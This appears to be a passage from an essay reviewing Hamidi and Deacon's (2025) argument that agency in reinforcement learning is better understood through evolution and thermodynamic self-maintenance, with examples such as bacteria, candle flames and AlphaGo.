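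Besides the reward hypothesis, they criticise the assumption that learning ends when the agent finds a solution. They would rather study agents that keep adapting. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) reply that evolution is the obvious model for this. It has no final solution, and it keeps producing variety because organisms can move into new niches instead of competing for old ones. A single requirement, surviving long enough to reproduce, has also led to abilities as different as flight and hearing. They suggest that a similar selection process may take place among patterns of activity in the brain, but admit that this is a hypothesis.

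Hamidi and Deacon don't think evolution explains agency. Natural selection works only on things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how such things first arose. They turn to thermodynamics for that explanation. A living cell has to keep taking in energy and materials to avoid equilibrium, which would kill it. They argue that any theory of agency has to start from this process, though they don't claim that it is enough to explain human agency.

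This proposal would remove some of the arbitrary choices. A bacterium maintains its own boundary, and its need to stay alive doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using fuel, but flames don't pass on variations that selection could act on, so the proposal can probably exclude them. The proposal is harder to apply to software. AlphaGo's network does nothing to keep itself running, so by this standard it isn't an agent, even though the easiest way to predict its moves is to assume it wants to win.
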